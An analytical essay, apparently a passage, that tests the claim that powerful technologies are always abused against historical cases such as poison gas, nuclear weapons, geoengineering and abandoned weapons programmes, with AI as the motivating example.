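# Are powerful technologies always abused? Testing the claim against the historical record

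## What the claim says and what would count against it

Many warnings about dangerous technology rest on an argument from history. People have turned every powerful technology so far to harmful ends, the argument runs, so they will do the same with the next one. In the 2020s "the next one" is usually artificial intelligence (AI). An opinion piece, Digital Journal's *Good AI, Bad AI*, compresses the thought into four words, "All technologies are abused", and gives a box of matches as its example. Written out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

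1. People have abused every powerful technology so far.
2. AI is a powerful technology.
3. Therefore, people will abuse AI.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning enumerative induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out the standard form, in which someone observes a number of Fs, finds that all of them are G, and infers that all Fs are G. In a weaker form, they infer only that the next F will be G. The weaker form is enough for the argument about AI, which doesn't need a law covering all technologies. In both forms, the premises can be true and the conclusion false. How strongly the premises support the conclusion depends on how complete the list of past cases is and how closely the new case resembles them.

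Whether people believe the claim matters a good deal. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people think technology drives history, and that this belief has effects whether or not it is true. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments may lose the option of restraining AI unless they act early to preserve it. A government that thinks restraint always fails has little reason to act early.

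### Three versions of the first premise

The universal version of the claim is that people eventually abuse every powerful technology on a wide scale. A single counterexample would disprove it, however many other technologies have been abused. The counterexample must be a powerful technology that somebody could have built and used but that never came into wide harmful use.

The statistical version of the claim is that people abuse most powerful technologies. A single case can't refute this version and can barely support it. Only a count can test it, and the count must include technologies that people didn't abuse as well as those they did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian lists 20 technologies that people abused widely. If she then finds 5 that people could have abused but didn't, the share abused is 20 out of 25, or 80%. If she finds 60, it is 20 out of 80, or 25%. An essay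 from the venture capital firm a16z, which is optimistic about AI, grants that "many new technologies have led to bad outcomes". That is surely right, but "many" could be a large or small share of all new technologies.

The minimal version holds only that every powerful technology is abused by someone at least once. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton came close to it in an interview with the *New York Times* when he left Google, saying, in a remark TechRadar reprinted, that he found it "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from putting AI to bad uses. To refute this version, a critic would have to show that no government, company or criminal had ever abused some powerful technology, even in secret, which is close to impossible for anything many people can get hold of. But the version is hard to refute because it claims so little, since one poisoning satisfies it as well as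 a war with a million dead. It becomes alarming only for a technology with which a single abuse could kill on an enormous scale, and then the alarm comes from a separate premise about what one use can do, to which the historical record of abuse adds little.

In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish between these versions, and the grammar makes them easy to confuse. "Powerful technologies are abused" is what linguists call a generic, a general statement without a word like "all", "most" or "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that whether people accept such statements depends only loosely on frequency. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", though only about 1% of ticks do, and reject "humans are right-handed", though more than 90% of humans are. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) reviews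 competing explanations, one of which is that generics about danger work as warnings. On this account, people generalize from few cases because avoiding a harmless mosquito takes almost no effort, while failing to avoid an infected one can be fatal.

Experiments give the warning account modest support. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, ran three preregistered experiments. In one, 329 participants looked at grids of invented animals from two islands. Between 12% and 92% of the animals had a given feature, which was either harmless, such as dark blue wings, or dangerous, such as high aggression. The participants then rated whether one could assert a general statement about each island's animals. Across the experiments, danger made people readier to accept the general statement, though by less than earlier work had suggested.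 The participants were not judging technologies, but if the warning account is even partly right, "technologies are abused" could be a sensible rule of caution even though it is a poor estimate of how often abuse happens.

The sentence can also be read as a claim about what technologies are disposed to do, rather than how often they are abused. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* describes an account of generics as statements about dispositions. On this account, something in the nature of mosquitoes makes them suited to carry the virus, whether or not a given mosquito has it. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made a similar claim about technology when he told CNBC that all inventions have the potential to serve as "both a tool and a weapon" (reported in Fortune, 2023). No history of restraint could contradict him, since a technology that nobody ever abused may still have had that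 potential. His remark also implies nothing about what people will do. The American Spectator's *AI Will Not Destroy Humanity* mixes the two readings in one list. It notes that aircraft changed warfare, which is a fact about what happened, and that rockets "can carry warheads" and nuclear energy "could destroy the world if misused", which are facts about what might happen.

A defender of the claim can answer any counterexample with "not yet". A prediction with no deadline can never be proved wrong, so history can test only the claim that powerful technologies have always been abused so far. "Not yet" is a fair reply about a weapon that became feasible last year, but it grows weaker with every decade in which people could have used a weapon and didn't.

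### Fixing the terms

A powerful technology is one that lets its user do harm, or gain advantage over others, on a scale that earlier means did not allow. Matches do not qualify, because people could burn down a city long before anyone sold matches. The definition depends on what a technology makes possible, not on whether anyone wanted to use it. If a technology counted as powerful only after its users had found it irresistible, the universal version of the claim would be true by definition, because any technology that people showed restraint in using would not count as powerful.

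Many powerful technologies are dual use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful applications. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann thought this so pervasive that nobody could permanently separate the useful techniques from the dangerous ones. Dual use also makes it harder to count how many technologies have been abused, because the answer depends on how broadly each one is defined. Lasers as a whole have many military uses, but lasers built to blind people permanently have a very different history.

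The result depends most on how "abuse" is defined. If any harm counts, the claim is true whatever else the historical record shows, because every technology has hurt someone. A strict standard counts only breaches of a written rule, which often excludes the first uses of a new technology. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of past attempts to limit weapons, recount that the Hague declarations of 1899 prohibited gas-filled projectiles but not gas in canisters, and that Germany exploited the gap early in the First World War. By the letter of that declaration, those attacks were not abuse. Taken further, the strict standard implies that a weapon too new for any treaty to mention can't be abused at all, which makes the universal version of the claim false by definition.

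A workable standard lies between these. Abuse is deliberate use that causes serious harm and breaks a rule or norm widely held at the time or soon afterwards. "Deliberate" excludes accidents. The reference to norms covers the canister attacks, since the prohibition on poison in war goes back to ancient times, as Scharre and Lamberth note. "Soon afterwards" is included because people sometimes grasp how terrible a weapon is only after someone has used it. It is also the least precise part of the definition, since someone has to decide how much time it allows. Most importantly, the standard should be set before looking at the cases and not changed afterwards.

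Restraint means that people who could build or use a technology decide not to, or decide to stop. A state that lacked the money or the knowledge of physics to build a technology was not restraining itself. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines restraint in nearly the same way, as a decision to hold off indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. The research group AI Impacts uses a far stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of case studies. It looks for cases where an actor could expect substantial value from a technology but passed it up because it would harm others.

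The broad and strict tests differ widely. Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers found carrying it. The withdrawal counts as restraint under the broad test but fails the strict one, because the bayonet endangered Germany's own soldiers.

Arms control is the usual name for agreements between states, formal or tacit, that limit the development, possession or use of weapons. Such agreements can keep the underlying technology from spreading, cap the number of weapons, or permit a weapon but restrict how an army may use it. A preemptive ban is a prohibition that states agree to before a weapon has been widely deployed. Scharre and Lamberth see such bans as easier in one respect, because no army depends on the weapon yet, but harder in another, because nobody knows yet what they would be giving up.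 Verification is how the parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. It may involve inspectors, or only each side's own satellites and spies.

A base rate is the share of past cases of a kind that had a given outcome, which a forecaster takes as a starting estimate for a new case. The reference class is the set of past cases to which the forecaster compares the new one. The choice of class can reverse the answer. If nuclear weapons count as one technology, they are a single case of use, because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But if each country's weapons programme counts as a case, then according to Verfassungsblog's figures, states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 programmes and abandoned most of them.

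### A scale of outcomes

A plain division into "abused" and "not abused" is too crude for this record. Few arms control agreements are free of violations, as Scharre and Lamberth observe, and even the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons have had their violators. If one breach meant failure, almost nothing would count as success. Five outcomes cover the ground better, where "use" means use for the harmful purpose in question:

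1. Never built. The physicist Edward Teller planned a nuclear weapon with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The plan stayed on the drawing board.
2. Built but not used. Hydrogen bombs have been in arsenals since the 1950s, and no state has used one in war.
3. Used and then renounced. Verfassungsblog lists the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era among the efforts that treaties brought to an end.
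4. Used by a few violators. Most states now keep chemical weapons out of war, but Bashar al-Assad used poison gas against his own people in Syria.
5. Used widely. In the Second World War, air forces bombed cities on a scale that earlier attempts at regulation had meant to prevent.

A technology that stays at "never built" or "built but not used" on this scale contradicts the universal and minimal versions of the claim and counts against the statistical one. A technology that only a few actors used counts against the universal and statistical versions, whether or not those actors later renounced it, but it can satisfy the minimal version if the use was an abuse. Only wide use supports all three versions.

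Technologies also move along the scale, so each placing needs a date. Poison gas belonged at "used widely" in 1917 and belongs at "used by a few violators" now. The universal version of the claim depends on the worst point a technology has reached, so gas counts as a confirming case, whatever armies did afterwards. The later date is relevant to whether restraint can be recovered once it has failed. Not every low placing is reassuring, because a weapon that states have built but not used still exists, and a single decision can change its place on the scale.

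### Where the three views part

There are three competing explanations for this record. The inevitability view holds that people will sooner or later do whatever a technology makes possible, including abuse. The restraint view holds that societies often hold back from tempting technologies and that histories undercount these cases. The usefulness view holds that restraint lasts mainly where a technology offers little that its users cannot get in other ways.

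The first disagreement is over how to count cases. A list compiled from memory will lean towards abuse, because a bomb that was dropped leaves ruins and archives, while a weapon that a committee rejected may leave only a memo. People dispute how large this bias is, and whether the restraint cases involved real temptation. Giving up a weapon that nobody much wanted proves little about what people do when they want one badly. Supporters of the restraint view and the usefulness view can disagree about how much anyone wanted the weapon given up under a particular treaty.

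The next disagreement is over why people abused some technologies and left others alone. Moral revulsion, fear of retaliation, clear rules and lack of military value are all possible explanations, and in many cases several were present at once. The last disagreement is over which past cases AI resembles. Scharre and Lamberth liken it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, general-purpose technologies that no state could have renounced, and contrast it with single weapons such as the blinding laser. They add that states tried to limit particular weapons that grew out of industrial technology, and sometimes succeeded. On that comparison, a forecast for AI as a whole would start from a different base rate than a forecast for one military use of it.

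## The view that what can be done will be done

"What can be done will be done" combines three predictions: that somebody will build the technology, that it will spread, and that somebody who has it will abuse it. Each needs its own argument, because a state can build a weapon and keep the design to itself, and a weapon that nine states own can go unused for decades. The best-known defenders of the inevitability view argue mostly for the first two predictions. The argument for the third is usually that even if abuse is unlikely in any one case, it becomes likely across many actors and long stretches of time.

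### Von Neumann's case against bans

Von Neumann was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when he published *Can We Survive Technology?* in 1955. He thought industrial societies had long absorbed the strains of new machinery by spreading over more of the globe, and that they now had no room left to expand. He called one response, forbidding the most dangerous technologies, a "pseudosolution".

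John von Neumann argued that the sciences are so intertwined that nobody could permanently suppress one branch without stopping technical progress altogether. He thought nobody could "separate the lions from the lambs", meaning the harmful techniques from the useful ones. As evidence, he cited governments' efforts to keep secret military science apart from open science, which worked for perhaps five years at a time. Five years can be long enough for a military secret, but a ban on a dangerous technology would have to last much longer.

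A ban also puts "a competitive premium on infringement" because the forbidden technique is close to permitted ones and has military uses. Whoever cheats gains an advantage over everyone who complies, so the ban would have to be enforced worldwide. But an authority strong enough to do that could exist only once states had settled the quarrels that made the ban necessary. This is the hardest of his arguments to answer because it doesn't assume that anyone is wicked; even a government that would happily live without the weapon has to consider what its rivals are doing.

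Finally, he thought that prohibiting invention was so contrary to the spirit of industrial civilization that people would accept it only after the disasters had happened. Even the Second World War had not disillusioned them enough, since the worst-hit places had gone straight back to industry.

He gave control of the climate as an example of what was coming. Dust from the Krakatoa eruption of 1883 stayed in the stratosphere for about three years. He reckoned that if it had stayed for fifteen, it might have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit. A microscopic layer of coloured matter spread over an ice field could melt it, at a cost comparable to that of building the railways. He expected people to start intervening within a few decades, and he warned that even the most constructive schemes would supply the knowledge for climatic warfare. He wrote that once such possibilities become actual,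 "they will be exploited".

"Exploited" is vaguer than "abused", so a government could fulfil the forecast just by using weather control to water its deserts. But the forecast has a rough date, which is rare in this literature, and the later history of weather warfare gives some idea of how accurate it was.

Von Neumann wasn't a fatalist about the outcome. He would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that anyone would manage it and put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". A blunter line attributed to him, "technological possibilities are irresistible to man", does not appear in the 1955 essay. A guide to technological determinism from Aberystwyth University quotes it from a 1971 book by the historian Lewis Mumford.

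### The technological imperative

The same guide calls the general doctrine by its usual name, the technological imperative, and separates three readings of it. The first is that if people can do something, they ought to do it, and the second is that they must do it to keep a system running. The third, the only one that is a prediction, is that they will inevitably do it in time.

Aberystwyth University cites 1968 work on this view by Hasan Ozbekhan, who was a critic of it. The subtitle of his *The Triumph of Technology*, "'Can' Implies 'Ought'", reverses the philosophers' maxim that "ought" implies "can". He wanted planners to settle their norms first and then judge what was feasible in light of them. That advice would be pointless if nobody could resist a feasible project.

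In *The Technological Society*, the French social theorist Jacques Ellul presented it as a law that what can be done will be done. He used "technique" to mean any method organized for efficiency, including office routines as well as engines. He wrote that any such method is "necessarily used as soon as it is available", whether the result is good or bad. He took as his motto a remark that the politician Jacques Soustelle made about the atomic bomb in May 1960: "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

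Ellul's best evidence is simultaneous invention. By 1939, he noted, atomic research had reached almost the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France. After that, invasion, defeat and shortages of material decided who got the bomb first. This is good support for the prediction that somebody will build a technology once it is possible, because if five countries are at nearly the same stage, one country's refusal to continue changes little.

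Ellul also argued that nobody could have had atomic power without first passing through the bomb, because the bomb is the simpler application. The history only partly supports this. According to von Neumann, reactors had existed for about fifteen years by 1955 and had been used for most of that time to make plutonium. Power stations did come later, as Ellul said, but the order partly reflects what governments were paying for, and Ellul conceded that the needs of war had steered the research.

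Soustelle's bomb is an awkward example for the claim that people use every available technique. France first tested a nuclear weapon in February 1960 and has never used one in war. Ellul could reply that a bomb is in use whenever it deters somebody, but then his law no longer predicts anything that most people would call abuse.

Ellul rejected the distinction between using a technique and abusing it. He held that a man who kills his neighbour with a car commits a crime and does not make a technical use of the car. His own example was the police, who develop files and surveillance to catch criminals. To be sure of catching every criminal they must watch everyone, so the methods spread to the whole population without any minister deciding on tyranny. This mechanism is plausible and needs no bad actor, but it is less clear what could count as evidence against his law that what can be done will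 be done. Ellul allowed that people sometimes abandon a technique because of harms they had not foreseen, but he treated such cases as the start of an improvement in technique.

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) described a more modest imperative that did not depend on "any occult force". Technologies need particular surroundings to work. People who choose the car must then supply fuel, repair shops and highways, and people who come to rely on electricity must build power stations. Because this necessity begins only after the choice, it helps explain why societies find it hard to give up a technology once they have arranged their lives around it, but has no bearing on whether they had to adopt it.

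### Completion and containment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful statement of the first prediction in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The order may depend on funding and fashion, but people will obtain even neglected capabilities in the end, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

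Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while research continues elsewhere. Historical examples of such permanent restraint are hard to find because the conjecture has no deadline. It also concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so a state that gives up one weapon but gets the same effect from another has not contradicted it.

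The conjecture also does not extend to abuse. Bostrom wrote that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, "or even that it will be used at all". In a shorter essay with the same title, he added a competitive mechanism much like von Neumann's. When one country adopted policies that stopped growth, development continued elsewhere until other countries could invade that country or force it to reform. The exception he described is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which would have no outside competitor.

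Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a current version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that AI agents that fully replace human workers "will inevitably be created" because such agents will be far more useful than tools that merely assist people. In their view, we can only hasten the change or wait for others to start it. In a point-by-point rebuttal, Cosmos Institute objected that calling this outcome inevitable excuses people who accelerate harmful technologies, and that societies have steered technology before. The first objection is fair, but it doesn't bear on whether the forecast is true.

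Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and now head of Microsoft AI, focuses more on how technologies spread. *From the Page* (Suleyman, 2025), an extract from his book *The Coming Wave*, defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage. The containment problem is that inventors soon lose control of what they have made. Edison wanted the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity, but most people wanted to play music on it. Suleyman argued that the potential harms grow as more people get access to more powerful tools. His examples are better evidence that inventors lose control of technologies than that people abuse them. Playing music on the phonograph did not wrong anyone, and the refrigerator makers who damaged the ozone layer did not intend to.

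According to Air University's review of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, all of which spread across the world, and recalls the Ottoman Empire's failed attempt to restrict printing. That is a strong record, but it may partly reflect how the category is defined, since a technology that stayed in one region would be unlikely to be called "general-purpose".

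Nuclear weapons are his partial exception. The summary by Boston, in *The Coming Wave*, calls them "one of the most contained technologies in history", but says the problem is still unsolved because a bad actor might build or acquire one. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* shows how unusual this containment is. Jet engines, radar, microwave ovens and electronic computers date from the same decade as the bomb, and virtually all the inventions of that time have spread everywhere. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about two dozen keep some capacity to develop them and states as poor as North Korea and Pakistan have built them. So the prediction that technology "will spread" was wrong, or at least very premature, about the most powerful technology of its generation.

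Suleyman answers that AI differs from the bomb in the ways that matter. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), he noted that a nuclear weapon has one purpose while a computer has many, and that containment gets harder as uses multiply and prices fall. He wrote that containment is "not, on the face of it, possible", and yet it "must be possible". These statements are easier to reconcile if "containment" changes meaning between them. A reviewer in Raspberry Pi Magazine complained that Suleyman first uses the word for the complete removal of a technology and later for something close to regulation, which has worked many times, including for cars and guns.

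The third prediction has fewer outright defenders. One was the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow, in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 speech. He said that plutonium was relatively easy to make and that a dozen or more states could arm themselves in perhaps six years. He argued that if enough states made enough bombs, some would go off "through accident, or folly, or madness", and that scientists knew this "with the certainty of statistical truth". He expected this to happen within ten years at most unless there was an agreement to limit nuclear weapons, starting with a halt to tests.

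| | Will be built | Will spread | Will be abused |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann | Yes; bans will not hold | Yes; more countries will arm | Climate control "will be exploited", but disaster is avoidable |
| Ellul | Yes | Yes, wherever a country has the means | People will use it regardless of morals; he rejects the term "abuse" |
| Bostrom | Yes, if development continues | No claim | No claim; it may go unused |
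| Suleyman | Yes, for AI | Yes, unless contained | Increasingly likely without containment |
| Snow | Already built | Yes, within six years | Yes, within ten, unless states agree on limits |

### Many actors over a long time

Snow's "statistical truth" has a simple form. Suppose that *n* actors could abuse a technology, and that each has the same chance *p* of doing so in any given year, whatever the others do and whatever happened before. The chance that one actor gets through one year without abuse is 1 − *p*. Over *T* years there are *nT* such actor-years, and multiplying the chances together gives (1 − *p*)^(*nT*) for a completely clean record. The chance of at least one abuse is therefore

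1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*)

If each actor has an independent 1% chance per year of misusing a technology, the chance that at least one of ten actors misuses it within 30 years is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With two actors, it is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. Cutting each actor's yearly chance to 0.1% lowers the ten-actor figure to 26%, but if the technology then becomes cheap enough for a hundred actors, the figure rises back to 95%. Falling prices worry people like Suleyman so much because they can make the total risk alarming even when every actor is quite trustworthy.

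The formula gives the probability that at least one actor abuses the technology at least once, which is the minimal version of the claim. In the ten-actor example, the expected number of abuses over 30 years is three, which looks more like a few violators than wide use. The probability approaches certainty only because *p* never changes and the actors never influence one another.

Snow's own forecast is a partial test. China exploded its first bomb in 1964, within the six years he gave. But his 1970 deadline passed, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 or ever caused a nuclear explosion by accident. His forecast was conditional, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did ban all tests except those underground, but the arms race he feared continued.

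In *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye argued that the chance of nuclear war in one period can depend on what happened in the period before. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963, he argued, precisely because it had been so likely during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons, he wrote, instead compare the risk to repeated coin flips, so that a 1% chance of war in 40 years becomes 99% in 8,000. (The formula for independent chances actually gives about 87%.)

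If the yearly chance of abuse falls fast enough, abuse never becomes certain. Nye quoted a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and each year's chance is 80% of the last, the total for all time is about 1% ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5%. A slower decline may not be enough. If the chance goes from 1% to a half of 1%, then a third, and so on, the yearly figures add up without limit and war is certain in the end, although after 8,000 years the total would be only about 9%. Nobody has shown that any real danger shrinks by a fifth every year, but Garwin's calculation does establish that an event isn't bound to happen just because its chance is never zero.

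When actors share a norm, their choices are no longer independent. Suppose ten states all keep a norm or all drop it together, with a 1% chance each year that they drop it. The chance of abuse over 30 years is then 26%, the same as for a single state, instead of the 95% it would be if each state had its own independent 1% chance. But if they drop the norm, all ten abuse the technology at once.

Deterrence also restrains both sides, including the stronger one. Nye reported that even a slight prospect of nuclear war deterred President Kennedy, whose nuclear arsenal was far larger than the Soviet one. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of such a war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33% and 50%. Mutual threats can keep the risk of nuclear war low in most years and raise it very high in a few. If deterrence fails, the first use of a nuclear weapon makes a second much more likely.

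Imitation makes misuse more common. Once one side has broken a rule, the other has less reason to keep it, as happened with poison gas. Fear can have the same effect before anyone has broken a rule. Snow recalled that Allied scientists felt they had to make the atomic bomb because they thought, until 1944, that Germany might make one, though it never did.

Using a single value for *p* also hides differences between technologies. Suppose nobody is tempted to abuse half of all powerful technologies, so *p* is zero for those, and each actor has a 2% chance per year of abusing each of the others. The average is still 1%, but across ten actors and 30 years, somebody abuses about 50% of the technologies, rather than the 95% that a uniform 1% would give. Whether the inevitability view is right about a given technology then depends mostly on which half it belongs to, and the formula can't determine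 that.

The nuclear record allows a rough estimate of the risk of use. Since 1945, today's nine nuclear states have held these weapons for a combined total of about 500 years. If each state had independently run a 1% risk of using one every year, the chance of no use in that time would be under 1%. So either the actual risk was lower, the states' risks weren't independent, or the world was very lucky. But at the usual 5% threshold, the record is still compatible with an annual risk of about 0.6% per state. At that rate, and still assuming independence, the chance that at least one of the nine states would use a nuclear weapon in the next 30 years is roughly 80%.

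## The view that restraint is common and easily overlooked

Matthijs Maas, who wrote *Paths Untaken*, has been compiling evidence for the restraint view in a list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas put the total at about 160 candidates and said that many needed much more investigation.

Some proposed cases of restraint are only delays, in which people did not know they could use the technology safely and profitably. According to Maas's essay in Verfassungsblog, weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also attributes the decline of the early electric car in America partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, though weak batteries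 seem a more likely cause.

Other cases fit the restraint view better. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material. The United States dropped plans for cruise missiles with nuclear ramjet engines, partly because of the risks and its treaty commitments. It also abandoned Project Westford, a scheme to protect its radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. His list also includes the many abandoned nuclear weapons programmes.

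Maas thinks the list is probably too short, because unbuilt weapons leave little trace. Some refusals left no public record, and in other cases nobody today has reason to suspect that the technology was ever a serious option. Historians may also assume that a state rejected a weapon because it knew the weapon could never work, when the state actually found it promising but too dangerous. This is plausible, but we can't work out from missing records how many refusals the list leaves out.

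Maas also acknowledges that some governments stopped because they thought a technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure only "in a few cases". This weakens the case considerably that people will refuse a dangerous technology they badly want, but it matters less for whether everything possible gets built, since a project cancelled over its budget also goes unbuilt.

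### Valuable technologies that people turned down

To avoid this problem of motives, AI Impacts uses a stricter test that counts only value given up out of concern for others. By 2023 its researcher Jeffrey Heninger had investigated three cases. The estimates below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. "Geoengineering" here means cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

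| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries, global organizations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
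| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards had more to fear from approving a trial than from blocking it |

Opposition to geoengineering stopped even very small experiments. Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) describes SCoPEx, a Harvard project that planned a test in northern Sweden that would release no particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, published a letter demanding the test's cancellation. About a month later the project's advisory committee put the test on hold, and it never took place. A British experiment, SPICE, also ended early, but its principal scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent.

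AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes restraint mainly to strong social norms, especially when governments back them with enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would risk its standing in medicine and perhaps its existence. Regulators have an incentive to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something that would have gone well. A small scientific community can also keep a subject off limits. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years.

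Restraint can also reinforce itself. Nuclear plants became cheaper to build as engineers gained experience, but public opposition and regulation slowed construction from about 1970. With fewer plants to learn from, builders stopped finding savings, and high costs became another reason not to build. Opponents of geoengineering likewise object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but showing that would require experiments.

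AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is who would have received the value. Earlier COVID vaccines would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. The financial incentive in these cases may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Also, most of the value forgone was in cheap power, a cooler climate and earlier vaccines, and pursuing these would not have been abuse. The cases are strong evidence against the prediction that somebody will develop whatever is possible and profitable, but much weaker evidence about whether a government will refrain from using a weapon against an enemy.

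In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that the usual starting assumption is backwards, because the world "barely pursues any technologies". She lists valuable technologies that people slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organized a moratorium on their own work.

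Grace adds that progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes that economic pressure to develop technology is real but weaker than people assume, and that treating any such pressure as unstoppable is a mistake.

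Restraint does not always require a treaty. Grace points out that almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, including people who find them more attractive, because it isn't done. The comparison is less reassuring for weapons, since a state that abandons restraint may win a war by doing so. Grace seems aware of this. She includes nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons in her list, but adds "or maybe these just aren't useful".

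### How a weapon becomes taboo

The political scientists Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the taboo on chemical weapons, a strong shared expectation that nobody should use them, owes a good deal to accident. Delegates at The Hague accepted the 1899 ban on gas shells, which nobody had yet developed, largely because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas-warfare departments in America and Britain exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and protect their budgets. This backfired when opponents of gas used the same frightening stories to argue against it.

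At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a complete ban on the first use of gas. A subcommittee of experts had unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The delegates accepted his proposal anyway, partly because they thought they were only repeating earlier bans. The treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which is still the central statement of the norm.

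Historians usually give three reasons why the main powers did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War: fear of retaliation, revulsion, and armies' lack of readiness. Price and Tannenwald argue that the lack of readiness was itself partly a result of revulsion and law, which had kept officers from adopting gas as a standard weapon. Fear of retaliation can't explain every case. American forces did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective, although they faced no threat of retaliation in kind.

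Governments also came to see not using poison gas as part of being a "civilized" state. This gave them a reason to follow the rule with each other, but it also gave them an excuse to gas people they called uncivilized, which Italy used in Ethiopia. But later violators rarely disputed the rule itself. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran in the 1980s, and even then said it supported the general prohibition.

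### Nuclear weapons since 1945

In the 1950s, several senior American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) quotes Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicting in 1956 that the world would accept their use "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles spoke of the "ultimate inevitability" that smaller, tactical nuclear weapons would gain conventional status. Yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Japan in August 1945.

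Forecasts of how far nuclear weapons would spread were wrong too. C. P. Snow predicted a dozen nuclear states by 1966, but there were fewer. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, yet only nine have it today.

Some countries have given up nuclear weapons or the chance to build them. Harrison reports that Sweden had the technical ability to build a bomb by the late 1950s but formally abandoned its programme in 1968. Its leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone and feared that it might draw Sweden into a war. They also wanted the money for the welfare state, and the public had turned against the bomb. Kazakhstan inherited a large Soviet arsenal in 1991, and its president hesitated to part with it, citing fear of Russia. The country gave up the weapons by 1995, after the United States provided money and technical help. Harrison's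 rough estimate, after a few hours of research on each case, is that protests raised the chance of disarmament by at most 15 percentage points in either country. Moral pressure probably helped, alongside strategic and financial reasons.

### Taboo, deterrence or luck

The standard explanation for why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945 is deterrence, the idea that states fear nuclear retaliation. This explains American and Soviet restraint well from the late 1950s, when each country could devastate the other, but it poorly explains restraint where nuclear retaliation was unlikely. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan, both without using nuclear weapons. Britain's nuclear weapons also did not stop Argentina from attacking British forces in the Falklands in 1982.

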